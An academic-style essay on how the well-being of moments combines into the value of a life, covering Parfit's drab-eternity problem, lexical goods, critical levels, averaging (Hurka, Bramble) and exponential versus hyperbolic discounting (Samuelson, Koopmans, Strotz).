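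A better argument for accepting the result reaches it in steps. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, which credits its argument to the philosopher Michael Huemer, begins with the principle that a life gets better if every day in it gets better and more good days are added at the end. Parfit's argument about populations has a similar first step. Its second step, adapted to a single life, is that the life improves if a good stretch loses a little and an equally long, worse stretch gains much more.

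The argument starts with a life of one century at 100. By the first principle, a century at 101 followed by nine centuries at 50 is better. The next step takes a little under 5 a year from the first century and gives 10 a year to one of the others. After nine such transfers, all ten centuries are at 60. Each repetition of the whole procedure, in the same proportions, makes the life ten times longer and multiplies its level by 0.6, so after nineteen rounds the level is below 0.01. If every step is an improvement, and whatever is better than a better life is itself better, then the drab life is better than the original century. Anyone who prefers the century has to say which step is wrong.

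### Goods that outrank any amount of lesser ones

Parfit denies that the two futures can be measured on a single scale. Each day of the Drab Eternity has some value for him, but no amount of that value could be as good as the Century of Ecstasy. He compares this with Mill's claim that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. Crisp interprets Mill as believing in discontinuities, meaning that some finite amount of a higher pleasure is worth more than any amount of a lower one. Conducting the Oxford Symphony at his degree ceremony might then be worth more to Haydn than the oyster's life, however long. If Haydn's pleasures were only many thousands of times as valuable as the oyster's, a long enough oyster life would match their total value.

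The simplest way to turn this into a rule is to keep two totals, one for higher goods and one for lower goods, and to use the second only to break ties in the first. This rule violates only one of the five conditions that Nebel lists for addition, the Archimedean condition. It is still a kind of summing, but each moment's value is now a pair of numbers. The rule also implies that one second of the higher good outranks any amount of the lower.

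Kraut makes the weaker claim that a *sufficient* amount of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower. This allows a brief higher pleasure to be outweighed, but if one can be, the claim conflicts with the separability of times. Suppose that a thousand years of basking is better than one hour of conducting. By separability, replacing one hour of conducting with a thousand years of basking improves a life, whatever else the life contains. So we can replace every hour of conducting in turn and end up with a finite amount of basking that is better than all of the conducting. Someone who thinks that an hour of Haydn's life could be outweighed but his whole life could not must therefore give up the sum, even in its two-column form.

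Both versions face an objection from small differences. Suppose someone can give up 1% of the quality of a life in return for 2% more time, so that a century at 100 becomes 102 years at 99. That looks like a good trade. But after 917 such trades, the quality is below 0.01 and the life lasts nearly eight billion years. If no length of drab life can match the original century, then at some point in the sequence no extension, however long, could make up for a 1% loss of quality.

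Such a point is hard to believe in. Parfit concedes that there is "a fairly smooth continuum" between Mozart and muzak, with Haydn not far below Mozart and other music not far below Haydn. He admits that his view sometimes seems "crazy" to him. Bramble objects that if Mozart's music just qualifies as one of the best things in life and Haydn's just misses, then even a little Mozart is better than any amount of Haydn. He quotes Stuart Rachels, who calls a similar implication "wildly implausible". Crisp accepts discontinuities but still finds it puzzling that a small change should make an infinitely large difference. We also can't dismiss the argument as a version of the heap paradox, in which removing single grains never seems to turn a heap into something else. The heap paradox depends on steps that seem to make no difference, whereas each step here is supposed to be an improvement, as Parfit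 points out about his own argument.

Kraut's weaker claim makes the break less strange, because it requires only that some long stretch at one level, rather than a brief taste, is better than any length at the next. Parfit later proposed another solution for populations, which Fanciullo discusses in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*. Two outcomes that differ in quality may be only imprecisely comparable, so that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Applied to a life, this would stop the sequence at a trade that is neither an improvement nor a loss. Fanciullo argues that the proposal still has objectionable implications for populations. For lives, it would mean giving up the idea that a single number can express the value of each life, and with it the ordinary sum.

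Bramble also objects that calling some goods superior doesn't explain how they could be. Dale Dorsey, whose account he discusses, appeals to a person's considered plans for her life. On Dorsey's view, every small pleasure adds something to lifetime well-being, but no number of them adds as much as even slight progress with those plans. Bramble replies that this still doesn't explain why enough small additions could never add up to as much as that progress.

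Kraut thinks no explanation is needed. In his view, people who have experienced both kinds of good can judge that enough of one is better than any duration of the other, and their experience justifies the judgement. He compares this to judging that a student who writes many C papers is worse than one who writes a few A papers. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because teachers usually judge students by their average. Ranking lives by their average would also place the oyster's long life below a shorter life with better moments, but Hurka shows that averaging has its own problems.

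Suffering raises a further difficulty for the two-column rule. Parfit insists that preventing great suffering can't rank wholly below preserving the best things in life. Suppose, then, that enough agony could outweigh all the goods in the Century of Ecstasy. If a long enough stretch of mild pleasure could make up for one minute of agony, then by separability a longer stretch could make up for all of that agony, and would be worth more than the Century. Someone who keeps separability and ranks the Century above any drab life must therefore say that no amount of mild pleasure makes up for a minute of agony.

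### Letting each further year count for less

Kraut mentions two other ways to keep the oyster's life from improving without limit. Its pleasures might eventually stop being good for it, or each might add less value than the one before, so that the total approaches a limit.

Limiting the value of the life as a whole doesn't help. If a good life with total T had the value T/(T + 1), no life could score above 1, but the life with the larger total, the oyster's, would still score higher. The reduction has to be made before the momentary utilities are added up.

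If each year has 1% less weight than the year before, so that γ is 0.99, the weights of an endless series of years add up to 100. A drab life at 0.01 a year can't be worth more than 1, however long it lasts, while the century at 100 a year is worth about 6,340. This weighted sum gives up the equal treatment of times that follows from Axiom 1.

The limit affects much better lives too. An endless life at 63 a year is worth 6,300, so it ranks below the century at 100, although each of its years is more than six thousand times as good as a drab one. The limit on misery is a more serious problem, because a life at −100 a year is never worth less than −10,000, however long it lasts. If someone lives a century at 100 and then suffers at −100 for ever, the century adds 6,340 and the endless suffering subtracts only 3,660. Under the rule, this is a good life, worth about 2,680.

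One might reduce the weights of good years and leave bad years at full weight. Suppose 999 of every thousand years in a life are at 100 and the remaining one is at −100. With their weights reduced, the good years can never add up to more than 10,000. After 100,000 years, the hundred bad years total −10,000, and from then on the life as a whole has negative value, which is hard to accept when 99.9% of its years are superb.

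Another option is to weight a good by how much of it the individual has already had, instead of by its date. Kraut's suggestion is of this kind, since he allows human goods to diminish in value later or more slowly than the oyster's pleasure. This avoids penalising a new kind of good for coming late. However, it abandons separability, because the value of tomorrow's bask depends on how many came before it. It also leaves open whether pain should be weighted in the same way. If it is, the ten millionth day of a dull ache may count for almost nothing, in which case relieving it does almost no good.

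### Counting only what exceeds a critical level

Population ethics has a device for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, on which a new life adds value only to the extent that it is better than some critical level above zero. The same device works within a life. With the critical level at c, the value of the life is

(u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)

If c is 1, the century at 100 is worth 9,900, while each year of the drab life subtracts 0.99 from its total. Lengthening the drab life therefore makes it worse, so it can never be as valuable as the century.

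The formula keeps the sum and separability, but moments between 0 and c reduce the value of the life even though they are good. It implies that someone whose remaining years would all be at 0.5 would do better to die at once, although each of those years would be pleasant. With c at 1, a thousand years at 0.5 come to −500, the same as five years at −99. The objection still applies just above c, since a life at 1.01 passes the excellent century after 990,000 years. Raising c to 50 would prevent this, but would also make eighty years at 49 a bad life.

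The level c is also probably just a new neutral level. Under this formula, c fits Broome's definition of the neutral level, so by that definition the years at 0.5 were never good. To describe them as good years that reduce the life's value, we need a separate test of how good a moment is, such as the hedonist's "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". The formula then subtracts a fixed amount for each year of being alive. Lee represents views on which life itself is good by a function from the length of a life to the value that living generates, and the total deduction, −cn, is such a function with a minus sign. Lee's own view, that life itself is neutral, rules out this deduction.

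One variant avoids this objection by counting moments between 0 and c as nothing, moments above c as their excess over c, and bad moments in full. The drab life then scores 0, and no good moment reduces a life's value. The variant satisfies all the axioms of Kahneman and colleagues' first theorem, because the function v must be non-decreasing but may be flat over part of its range. The drawback is that raising someone's years from 0.1 to 0.9 adds nothing to the value of her life. A life slightly above c can also still, if long enough, score higher than any excellent one.

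### Denying that small pleasures add to a life

Kraut considers the idea that an oyster, because it has no conception of itself as something that lasts, has one good now and another later but never more good over time. If so, its goods can't be added up. This might solve the problem for the oyster, but not for the Drab Eternity, because the person living that life can look ahead and count the days.

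Bramble's reply applies to people as well. He holds that a thing is good only if it makes somebody's life as a whole better in some way. A lick of a lollipop makes the person better off at that moment, but Bramble argues that each extra lick makes no difference to the life as a whole, so it isn't good. He is arguing against the claim that enough licks, spread over enough people, would be better than saving someone from a premature death. If he is right that extra licks add nothing to a life, then a million years of them wouldn't make one person's life better either.

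Bramble argues for this on several theories of well-being. On one, the better of two lives is the one a person would prefer after experiencing both from the inside. He thinks most people would have no preference between two lives that differed only by one short, mild headache. On another, well-being is the achievement of a person's central aims, and a passing headache doesn't interfere with that. Hedonism is the hardest case, because hedonists usually add up pleasures. Bramble compares the pleasurableness of a life with the colourfulness of a painting. A miniature of Jackson Pollock's *Blue Poles* may be more colourful than a huge canvas in one or two drab colours, and extending the drab canvas won't make it more colourful. Similarly, he suggests that the pleasurableness of a life depends on the variety of its pleasures and how pleasurable each is the first time, so repeating exactly the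 same pleasure may add nothing.

On this view, moments still have values, but the value of a life is not their sum, so adding a pleasant hour need not improve a life. Bramble acknowledges the objection that the view is as counterintuitive as what Broome accepts, since most philosophers agree that pleasure is good in itself. He replies that many people outside philosophy think it a sign of maturity not to care about scrapes or sweets, and that pleasure remains important because almost nobody could have a good life without plenty of it.

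Pain is a problem here too. Bramble allows that many mild headaches can make a life worse. But if one more headache never changed a life's value, a thousand added one at a time couldn't change it either. So some headaches must make a difference, and he needs to say which. On the version based on preferences, he says the number depends on the individual. On the hedonist version, repeated pains of the same kind might never count. But if that holds for severe pains as well as mild ones, a tenth year of exactly the same agony would make a prisoner's life no worse than nine years had.

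## Averaging the moments

A century at a utility of 100 a year has an average of 100, while a life at 0.01 a year has an average of 0.01 however long it lasts. Ranking lives by their average utility per moment therefore keeps a long, drab life from ranking above a shorter, much better one, without giving later years less weight or placing some goods above all others.

Averages need only an interval scale, so they also don't require a neutral level, which is hard to choose. Dupret and Plant say that on a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, a neutral level of 5 is arguably too high, because extending the life of someone below 5 would then count as a loss. They say 0 is arguably too low, because then even a life of constant agony could not be bad, and any particular level in between is arguably ad hoc.

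Averaging becomes a problem when lives differ in length. It ranks an hour at a happiness of 101 above a century at 100. The forum post *Population ethics and the value of variety* says that two years at a happiness of 1 seem obviously better than one year at 1.01, and that four years at 0.9 seem better still. It calls averaging "just silly" in such cases.

### Happy years that make a life worse

Hurka reached a sharper objection by distinguishing six versions of average utilitarianism, the moral theory that we should maximise average happiness. Each version combines happiness across people and across times, and can add or average across either. His version A1 adds up the happiness in each life and then averages the totals. A3 takes the average happiness per moment in each life and then averages those averages.

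A3 has a principled motivation. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked how an egoist can give equal weight to his own pleasures at different times but none to other people's, when weighing across times and weighing across people are problems of the same form. Hurka raises a similar question for anyone who averages across people but adds across times. Averaging across both people and times removes the inconsistency and avoids anything like the Repugnant Conclusion.

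Hurka then imagines a man who has enjoyed 1,000 units of happiness in every year of his life, on a scale where no one today exceeds 10. From now on he will enjoy 900 a year. After forty years at 1,000, another forty at 900 would lower his average to 950. A3 implies that he must not live those years, although they would be extremely happy, and that "we must therefore kill him". A1 does not imply this, because each further year adds 900 to his total.

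Under A3, the man should die because his future compares badly with his own past. Hurka shows this by contrasting A3 with another version, A4, which averages across the people alive at each moment and then across moments. Suppose the man has always been happier than everyone else and will remain so, while everyone else is becoming happier. A3 still implies that he should die, but A4 implies that he should stay alive, because he raises the average at every future moment.

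Someone who averages could reply that the value of a life doesn't settle what we may do to people, and that the man has a right not to be killed. That may be true, but if the average measures how good his life is for him, a painless death at forty would still benefit him, and he would have reason to regret each happy year he lived after that.

In the mirror case, someone suffers for ten years at −100 and then has a year at −50. Her total falls from −1,000 to −1,050, but her average rises from −100 to about −95.5, so the averaging rule implies that the extra year of suffering improved her life.

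Both results arise because averaging needs no neutral level, which is the feature that made it attractive. Any such rule must give the same ranking when every number shifts by the same amount. If we subtract 950 from Hurka's numbers, the man has had years at 50 and faces years at −50, so an early death might well be better for him. If we add 200 to the numbers in the mirror case, the woman has had ten years at 100 and has one at 150 to come, which is plainly worth living. Each shifted case gets the same ranking as its original, so averaging and every other such rule must be wrong about at least one case in each pair.

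### How a shared year can reverse a ranking

One year at 10 has a higher average than nine years at 9. If we add a year at 0 to each, the averages become 5 and 8.1, so the longer life now has the higher average. This violates the separability of times. The reversal happens because the year at 0 makes up half of the shorter life but only a tenth of the longer one. It could not happen if the original stretches were equally long, since we would add the same amount to both totals and divide both by the same number.

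Because of this failure, whether another year at 7 is good for an eighty-year-old woman can depend on how she fared as a baby, even if she remembers nothing of it and it no longer affects her. Average utilitarianism faces a similar difficulty, known as the Egyptology objection. If the average over all lives ever lived is what matters, whether it would be good to have a child today depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

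*Sum of Averages*, a paper in *Utilitas*, offers a version of the average view that is meant to escape this objection. This version averages well-being across people at particular times and then adds up the results, so ancient Egypt contributes a fixed amount whatever we do now. The same repair doesn't help someone who wants to average within a life. They would average the moments of each year and then add the yearly averages, which ranks lives exactly as the sum does because all years are equally long.

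### Which moments belong in the denominator

We also have to decide which times an average includes. Including neutral time pulls the average towards zero, contrary to Kahneman and colleagues' first axiom, so by this measure it makes good lives worse and bad lives better. For example, ten years at −8 followed by ten neutral years have an average of −4 rather than −8.

One response is to leave empty times out of the average. Bramble describes Rip, who was extremely well off as a child and again as an adult, but was unconscious for a very long period in between, when nothing was good or bad for him. Suppose he had twenty years at 8, then 160 years unconscious, then twenty more years at 8. His sum is 320 either way, but his average is 1.6 (320/200) if the unconscious years count as zeros and 8 (320/40) if they have no level at all.

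The philosopher Ben Bradley counts such years as zeros. He holds that a person's well-being is zero at any time when nothing is good or bad for them, including after death. This supports his argument in *Well-Being and Death* (2009) that death harms people after they have died, at the times when they would otherwise have been living well.

Bramble objects that most of us think Rip's average was very high, so his unconscious years must have had no level of well-being. He compares well-being to the volume of a radio. Turning the dial to zero leaves no sound, and taking away everything good or bad for a person similarly leaves no level of well-being. Bradley could answer that Rip's average was high for the years he was awake and low for all 200 years. The objection also matters little to Bradley, because he measures how pleasurable a life was by adding up its pleasures, and the unconscious years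 don't change the total.

The choice matters much more to someone who ranks lives by their average. If the unconscious years count as zeros, Rip's long sleep greatly lowers the average of an otherwise splendid life. If years after death also count as zeros, everyone's average keeps moving closer to zero as time passes. Stopping the count at a common date would prevent this, but all lives that began in the same year would then have the same denominator, so their averages would rank them just as their sums do.

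If the average leaves out unconscious years, a tiny change in experience can shift it a lot. Suppose Rip had a faintly pleasant dream the whole time, at 0.01. Those years would now count in the denominator, and his average would drop from 8 to about 1.6. By this measure, a barely noticeable pleasure would make his life far worse than no experience at all. Unconsciousness could also improve a good life. Someone whose days average 8 would do better to be under anaesthetic on a day that would otherwise be at 5, because a day with no level can't lower her average.

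A compromise is to give every life the same number of imaginary neutral years, say fifty, and include them in the denominator. The century at 100 is then worth 10,000/150, or about 67, while the drab life stays below 0.01 however long it lasts. A further year improves a life whenever that year's utility is higher than the life's value so far. After forty years at 1,000, Hurka's man has a life worth about 444, so years at 900 improve it.

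But the old problems return in longer lives. If the man had lived for more than 450 years at 1,000, further years at 900 would again make his life worse. Similarly, a year at −50 would improve a life that had already lasted more than fifty years at −100. The compromise also needs a neutral level for the imaginary years, so it loses one of the main advantages of averaging.

### What an average can tell us

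Averages and sums always rank lives of equal length the same way. If a choice affects only how good someone's years are, such as a choice between two treatments for a chronic pain that doesn't shorten life, it makes no difference which rule we use. The rules can give different answers about a treatment that prolongs life, and in those cases the average is open to Hurka's objection.

An average also measures how well a life went while it lasted, which the sum does not. A girl who dies at ten after a very happy childhood, at 8 a year, has a total of 80. So does someone who lives to eighty at 1 a year. Their averages, 8 and 1, capture an important difference between the two lives but leave out how much more the girl could have had, which is what was so bad about her death. Giving both the average and the length conveys all of this, and multiplying them gives the sum.

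*Population ethics and the value of variety* describes a case that seems to give averaging some support. After each year, a person takes a pill that erases their memory of it. The author finds that this weakens the intuition for adding up the years and slightly strengthens the intuition for averaging, and suggests that this is because people who forget an experience will repeat it. Eating the same ice cream twice may be twice as good, but watching the same great film twice with no memory of the first time seems less valuable, and writing the same song twice would be awful.

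If that explanation is right, the case supports valuing variety, which an average doesn't measure. Ten identical years at 8 have the same average as ten very different years at 8. A new kind of pleasure even lowers the average if it is milder than the pleasures the person already has.

### Judging a life by its best or worst moment

Some views ignore duration. Frugé, in *Aggregating Personal Value*, reads a passage in Friedrich Nietzsche as proposing that a life is as good as its highest point. Frugé notes that Hurka doubts Nietzsche fully endorsed this, because Nietzsche was more clearly concerned with comparing people, where he gave priority to the lives with the highest peaks. Hurka (2007), in *Nietzsche*, calls this view about people "maximax".

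The highest-point rule needs only an ordinal scale, and it prevents a long drab life from ranking above an excellent one. Under this rule, Hurka's man neither gains nor loses by living on at 900. The rule's treatment of suffering is much harder to accept. Once a person has had her best moment, even decades of torture can't make her life worse. In the mirror case, the year at −50 becomes the highest point, so the value of the life rises from −100 to −50.

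Binmore's *Life and Death* (2015) defends some of Epicurus's views against the utilitarian approach of welfare economics. According to Voorhoeve's *The Pleasures of Tranquillity* (2022), Binmore divides experience into episodes so finely that the person can't distinguish one part of an episode from another, then claims that she will be indifferent to how long the episode lasts by the clock. This seems doubtful for pain, since a patient may be unable to tell the fifth minute of a steady ache from the fourth and still want the ache to end.

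When he sets duration aside, Binmore values a life by its best and worst experiences and leaves their relative weight open. In a later book, he gives the worst experience absolute priority because he thinks Epicurus considered avoiding pain more important than seeking pleasure. The table applies these rules to the two earlier cases to show whether the added year makes the life better or worse.

| Rule | Years at 1,000, then one at 900 | Ten years at −100, then one at −50 |
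|---|---|---|
| Sum | Better | Worse |
| Average | Worse | Better |
| Highest point | No change | Better |
| Best and worst points, each with some weight | Worse | Better |
| Worst point first, best point to break ties | Worse | Better |

Both of Binmore's rules give the same results as the average, because the added year is the new worst point in the first case and the new best point in the second.

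Voorhoeve has a different objection to giving the worst experience priority. Someone might go through an agonising breakup with a fickle lover to find tranquillity later, rather than stay and suffer a duller, longer distress. Under the rule, leaving is a mistake if the breakup is the worst experience of her life, but it could well be worthwhile.

On Voorhoeve's own Epicurean view, the best life is one in which a person attains tranquillity and keeps it until death, however soon that comes. A tranquil person wants to be tranquil for as long as she lives, but she doesn't want to go on living in order to be tranquil. So if only frustrated desires can be bad for a thoughtful, informed adult, death is not bad for a tranquil one. Like this view, averaging implies that more time at a steady level doesn't make a life better. But Voorhoeve doesn't offer a complete ranking of lives, and he values tranquillity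 partly as an achievement of reason, so his view is not a formula for combining momentary pleasures.

Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, argues that Epicurus misunderstood his own hedonism, and that hedonism implies death normally harms people, even though there is no time at which it harms them. This conclusion follows if more pleasure makes a life better. A hedonist who averages could reject it by saying that death harms only people whose remaining years would have been better than their average so far. But then dying at forty would not harm Hurka's man, which is a good reason to prefer Broome's conclusion.

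### Who accepts the averaging rule

Defenders of averaging within a life are hard to find. Hurka rejects A3, and he considers the two versions that average across times but add across people probably the least attractive of the six. *Sum of Averages* averages across people and keeps the usual assumption that a life's value depends on lifetime well-being. Frugé surveys ways to combine the goods in a life and names nobody who averages them. The survey includes philosophers who add them up, others who care how they are spread over time, and Velleman, who denies that they combine at all.

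Frugé's own view leaves room for averaging. He argues that the right way to combine the goods and bads in a person's life depends on which way she values. One of his reasons is that what is good for a person must not be alien to her, and he thinks this applies to how her goods combine as well as to the goods themselves. If someone cared above all about her average, the average might be the right measure of her life, though not of anyone else's.

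According to Frugé, some attitudes can't play this role. If a person took a collection of bad things to be good for her overall, the same features would make her both drawn and averse to them, and he thinks such an attitude is too inconsistent to create value. Someone who welcomed a year at −50 because it raised her average to −95.5 would come close to this. But she would still regard her life as bad, so it is unclear whether Frugé's restriction excludes her.

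## Discounting later moments: formula, axioms and consistency

Discounting gives each moment a weight that depends on the delay D, the number of steps between the moment and the time of the evaluation. If w(D) is the weight at delay D, the value of a trajectory seen from its first step is

w(0)u₁ + w(1)u₂ + w(2)u₃ + …

The discounted sum used so far has w(D) = γᴰ, and economists call these weights exponential. Applied work often uses a discount rate ρ instead of the factor γ, with γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 3.5% a year gives a factor of about 0.966.

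Other weights also fall with delay, such as the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + D), which are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Whether it is rational to discount at all is a separate question from why the weights should have a particular shape.

### Samuelson's model and his doubts about it

The exponential formula became standard in economics through a 1937 paper by Paul Samuelson. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure the utility of income and used choices over time to do it.

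Samuelson imagined a person who receives a sum of money at the start of a period and spends it as she likes until the end, earning interest on whatever is left. He assumed that she maximises

J = ∫₀ᵇ U(x) e^(−πt) dt

Here x is her rate of spending at time t, U(x) is the utility she gets from it at that moment, π is her discount rate and b is the end of the period. Each unit of time multiplies the weight by e^(−π), the discount factor γ.

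If the assumption is right, we can infer the shape of U from her spending. Under her best plan, she can't gain by moving a dollar from one date to another. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and her discount rate is 3%. A dollar saved for ten years grows by a factor of e^0.5, while the weight on its utility shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.3). If her spending rises from $100 to $120 a day over those years, an extra dollar must be worth about 82% (e^(−0.2)) as much to her at $120 as at $100. We can also measure her discount rate, because it is the interest rate at which she would spend the same amount every day.

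Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such an integral, since this requires that satisfaction at each instant depends only on consumption at that instant. He made the discount rate constant for simplicity. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, he also wrote that the idea of the model influencing ethical judgements of policy "deserves the impatience of modern economists". The formula later became a norm of rational choice through the work of Robert Strotz and Tjalling Koopmans.

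### How separability and stationarity lead to exponential weights

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, put conditions on how a person ranks whole programs of consumption and derived impatience, a preference for having good things sooner. A program is an endless list (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) of what the person consumes in each period. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate his two central conditions in a simple form:

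- **Separability of the first two periods.** Which of two ways to fill the first two periods is better does not depend on what happens in later periods.
- **Stationarity.** If one program is better than another, it remains better when both begin a period later and the same consumption fills the gap.

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* illustrates stationarity with apples. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

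The argument for exponential weights starts by extending separability to all periods. Take several programs that share their first period. By stationarity, removing that period doesn't change how they rank, and what were periods 2 and 3 are now periods 1 and 2, which the first condition covers. By the same reasoning, every pair of neighbouring periods is separable. Because these pairs overlap, Gorman's theorem, which also lies behind the undiscounted sum, implies that programs rank by V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …

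Each period still has its own function V. Now delay every program by one period and put the same consumption c first. The total becomes V₁(c) + V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + …, in which V₁(c) is the same for every program. By stationarity, V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + … must therefore rank programs exactly as V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … does. Two such sums can agree on every ranking only if they differ in nothing but their unit and added constants. So V₂ is γ times V₁, V₃ is γ times V₂, and so on, with the same γ each time. Writing u for V₁ gives

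u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

The endless horizon, rather than any of these steps, makes γ less than 1. If γ were 1, a tiny improvement in every period would add up to an infinite gain, and no loss in the early periods could outweigh it. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude this with their tail robustness condition, which requires that a sufficiently remote future has little effect on preference. Koopmans relied on continuity, the condition that small changes to a program can't cause jumps in its value. In a later paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he reported that no utility function over all endless paths can be neutral about timing and also satisfy his other postulates.

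Stationarity is weaker than the axiom that gave all times equal weight in the undiscounted sum. Under that axiom, adding a neutral year to the start of a life leaves the life's value unchanged. Under stationarity, the extra year may reduce the value of every life, as long as it doesn't change the ranking of the delayed lives. With exponential weights, the extra year multiplies every total by γ.

Koopmans's original axioms imply that utility is bounded, which he had not intended. He required a ranking of all programs, but if utility has no upper limit, some programs have no finite discounted value. With γ at 0.9, for example, a program whose utility doubles every period has discounted terms that grow by 80% each period. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this by ranking only programs that satisfy tail robustness and are exactly as good as some constant program. They show that the axioms hold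 for these programs if and only if the person ranks them by a discounted sum.

Their theorem requires only an interval scale for u. Adding 3 to every period's utility adds 3/(1 − γ) to the discounted total of every endless program, so no ranking changes. In the earlier case of lives A and B, subtracting 3 from each year reversed the discounted ranking at γ = 0.9 because the lives differed in length. A finite life fits Koopmans's framework if we give "dead" its own number, as Adler does.

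The theorem also fixes γ, which choices between single dated rewards leave undetermined. Suppose someone prefers 15 units in twelve days to 10 units in ten days. We can model this choice with γ at 0.9, or square the utilities to 225 and 100 and use γ at 0.81. The second model squares each discounted utility in the first, so both rank every pair of single rewards identically. These choices therefore can't distinguish a steep discount rate from a mild one combined with a different utility scale. Programs with rewards in several periods can, because squaring each discounted utility before adding can change which program has the larger total.

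The conditions are open to doubt. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* describes someone who prefers the menu fish, vegetables, fish to the menu vegetables, fish, vegetables over three meals, but never wants fish twice in a row. If both menus follow a meal of fish, her preference reverses, which violates stationarity. By stipulation, she would enjoy the second fish as much as the first, so lower momentary utility can't explain the reversal. She cares about the pattern of meals, which no formula that adds up separate periods can represent.

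### How plans reverse

Samuelson's spender chooses her plan once, at the start. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether she would keep to it if she could reconsider. He assumed that the weight she gives a date depends on how far it is from the present, so the whole schedule of weights moves forward as time passes.

Strotz gives the example of a person who decides in 1956 how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958. Suppose she has $600 for the two years, and she gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to the current year and the two after it. If the utility of spending is its logarithm, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights. In 1956, the weights on 1957 and 1958 are 1/2 and 1/3, so she plans to spend $360 and then $240. In 1957, the weights are 1 and 1/2, so she abandons the plan and wants to spend $400 and leave $200,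 even though her income and tastes are as she expected.

The same thing can happen with a choice between two rewards. Suppose someone can have 10 units of utility on day 10 or 15 units on day 12, and doesn't have to choose until day 10. The table shows the value of each reward as seen from three days, under hyperbolic weights and under exponential weights with γ = 0.9.

| Seen from | 10 units, hyperbolic | 15 units, hyperbolic | 10 units, exponential | 15 units, exponential |
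|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 3.49 | 4.24 |
| Day 7 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.29 | 8.86 |
| Day 10 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 12.15 |

On day 0, the hyperbolic discounter divides 10 by 11 and 15 by 13, so the larger reward is worth more. On day 7, the two are worth the same, and on day 10 the smaller reward is worth twice as much as the larger. For the exponential discounter, the larger reward is worth 21.5% more throughout.

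The difference arises because exponential weights multiply a reward's value by γ² for two more days of waiting, however far away the reward is. Hyperbolic weights multiply it by (1 + D)/(3 + D), which is 11/13 when the earlier reward is ten days away but only 1/3 when it is available now. Exponential discounters can still be very impatient. With γ at 0.8, the person would prefer the 10 units whether she chooses on day 0 or day 10.

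Only exponential weights avoid such reversals in general. Suppose one further day of waiting reduces a reward's weight by a larger proportion at one delay than at another. Then for some pair of rewards a day apart, the person will prefer the larger, later one at one delay and the smaller, earlier one at the other, so their preference will reverse as the rewards approach. To prevent this, the ratio w(D + 1)/w(D) must be the same at every delay. If w(0) is 1 and the ratio is γ, then w(1) is γ, w(2) is γ² and so on. For continuous plans, Strotz proved that a plan stays optimal at every later date only if the weight falls at a constant proportional rate. A rate of zero also qualifies, so the undiscounted sum is time consistent.

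A simpler model, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, gives the present a weight of 1 and any later delay D a weight of βδᴰ, with β and δ both between 0 and 1. Bleichrodt and colleagues credit the model to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968 and say David Laibson popularized it in 1997. With β at 0.6 and δ at 0.95, waiting two more days reduces a reward's value by just under 10% as long as both rewards lie in the future, so the person prefers the 15 units on every day up to day 9. On day 10, the person prefers the smaller reward because it is now immediate and no longer multiplied by 0.6, which makes it worth 10, compared with about 8.1 for the larger one.

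Strotz describes two ways to deal with a foreseen reversal. One is precommitment, which means removing the later choice or penalizing it. Strotz had his annual salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The other is consistent planning, which means considering only plans that one will actually carry out. Suppose someone offers the hyperbolic discounter 1 unit immediately on day 0 if she gives up both later rewards. A naive person refuses because she expects to get the 15 units, which are worth 1.15 to her on day 0, but she ends up taking the 10 units, which were worth only 0.91 to her then. A consistent planner foresees this and accepts the offer.

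Precommitment has no downside in this example because she knows exactly what she will be able to choose. Strotz thought that people don't precommit more often because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they are also willing to give something up to keep their options open.

### Stationarity, consistency and unchanging preferences

Koopmans based exponential discounting on stationarity, and Strotz based it on consistency. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates these two easily confused conditions and adds a third, time invariance.

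Suppose we ask someone today how much money in a week would be as good as $100 now, and call her answer a. We also ask her today how much money in week 5 would be as good as $100 in week 4, and call this answer b. In week 4, we ask her how much money a week later would be as good as $100 immediately, and call this answer c.

- **Stationarity** requires a = b. Seen from a single date, delaying both payments equally makes no difference.
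- **Time invariance** requires a = c. She makes the same trade-offs about "now" and "in a week" whenever we ask.
- **Time consistency** requires b = c. Her ranking of two dated payments does not change as the dates approach.

If any two of these equations hold, so does the third. Someone who applies the same hyperbolic weights to the same delays every day satisfies time invariance but violates the other two. Her preferences are in one sense constant, but her plans change because her weights are tied to delays rather than to calendar dates.

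She could be consistent without stationarity if her weights were attached to calendar dates. Suppose she gives day 10 a weight of 1/11 and day 12 a weight of 1/13, and keeps those weights whatever day it is. She still prefers the 15 units when day 10 arrives. Strotz puts the calendar date into the momentary utility and only the distance from the present into the weight, because a reason for valuing a particular date may not grow stronger or weaker as the date approaches. For example, someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday.

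In many experiments, people choose at one date between pairs of rewards at different delays. Suppose a woman prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefers $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. Her choices violate stationarity, but as *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out, she hasn't yet reversed any preference. A year later she may still be willing to wait the extra week. Researchers have to assume time invariance to infer a reversal from her first answers.

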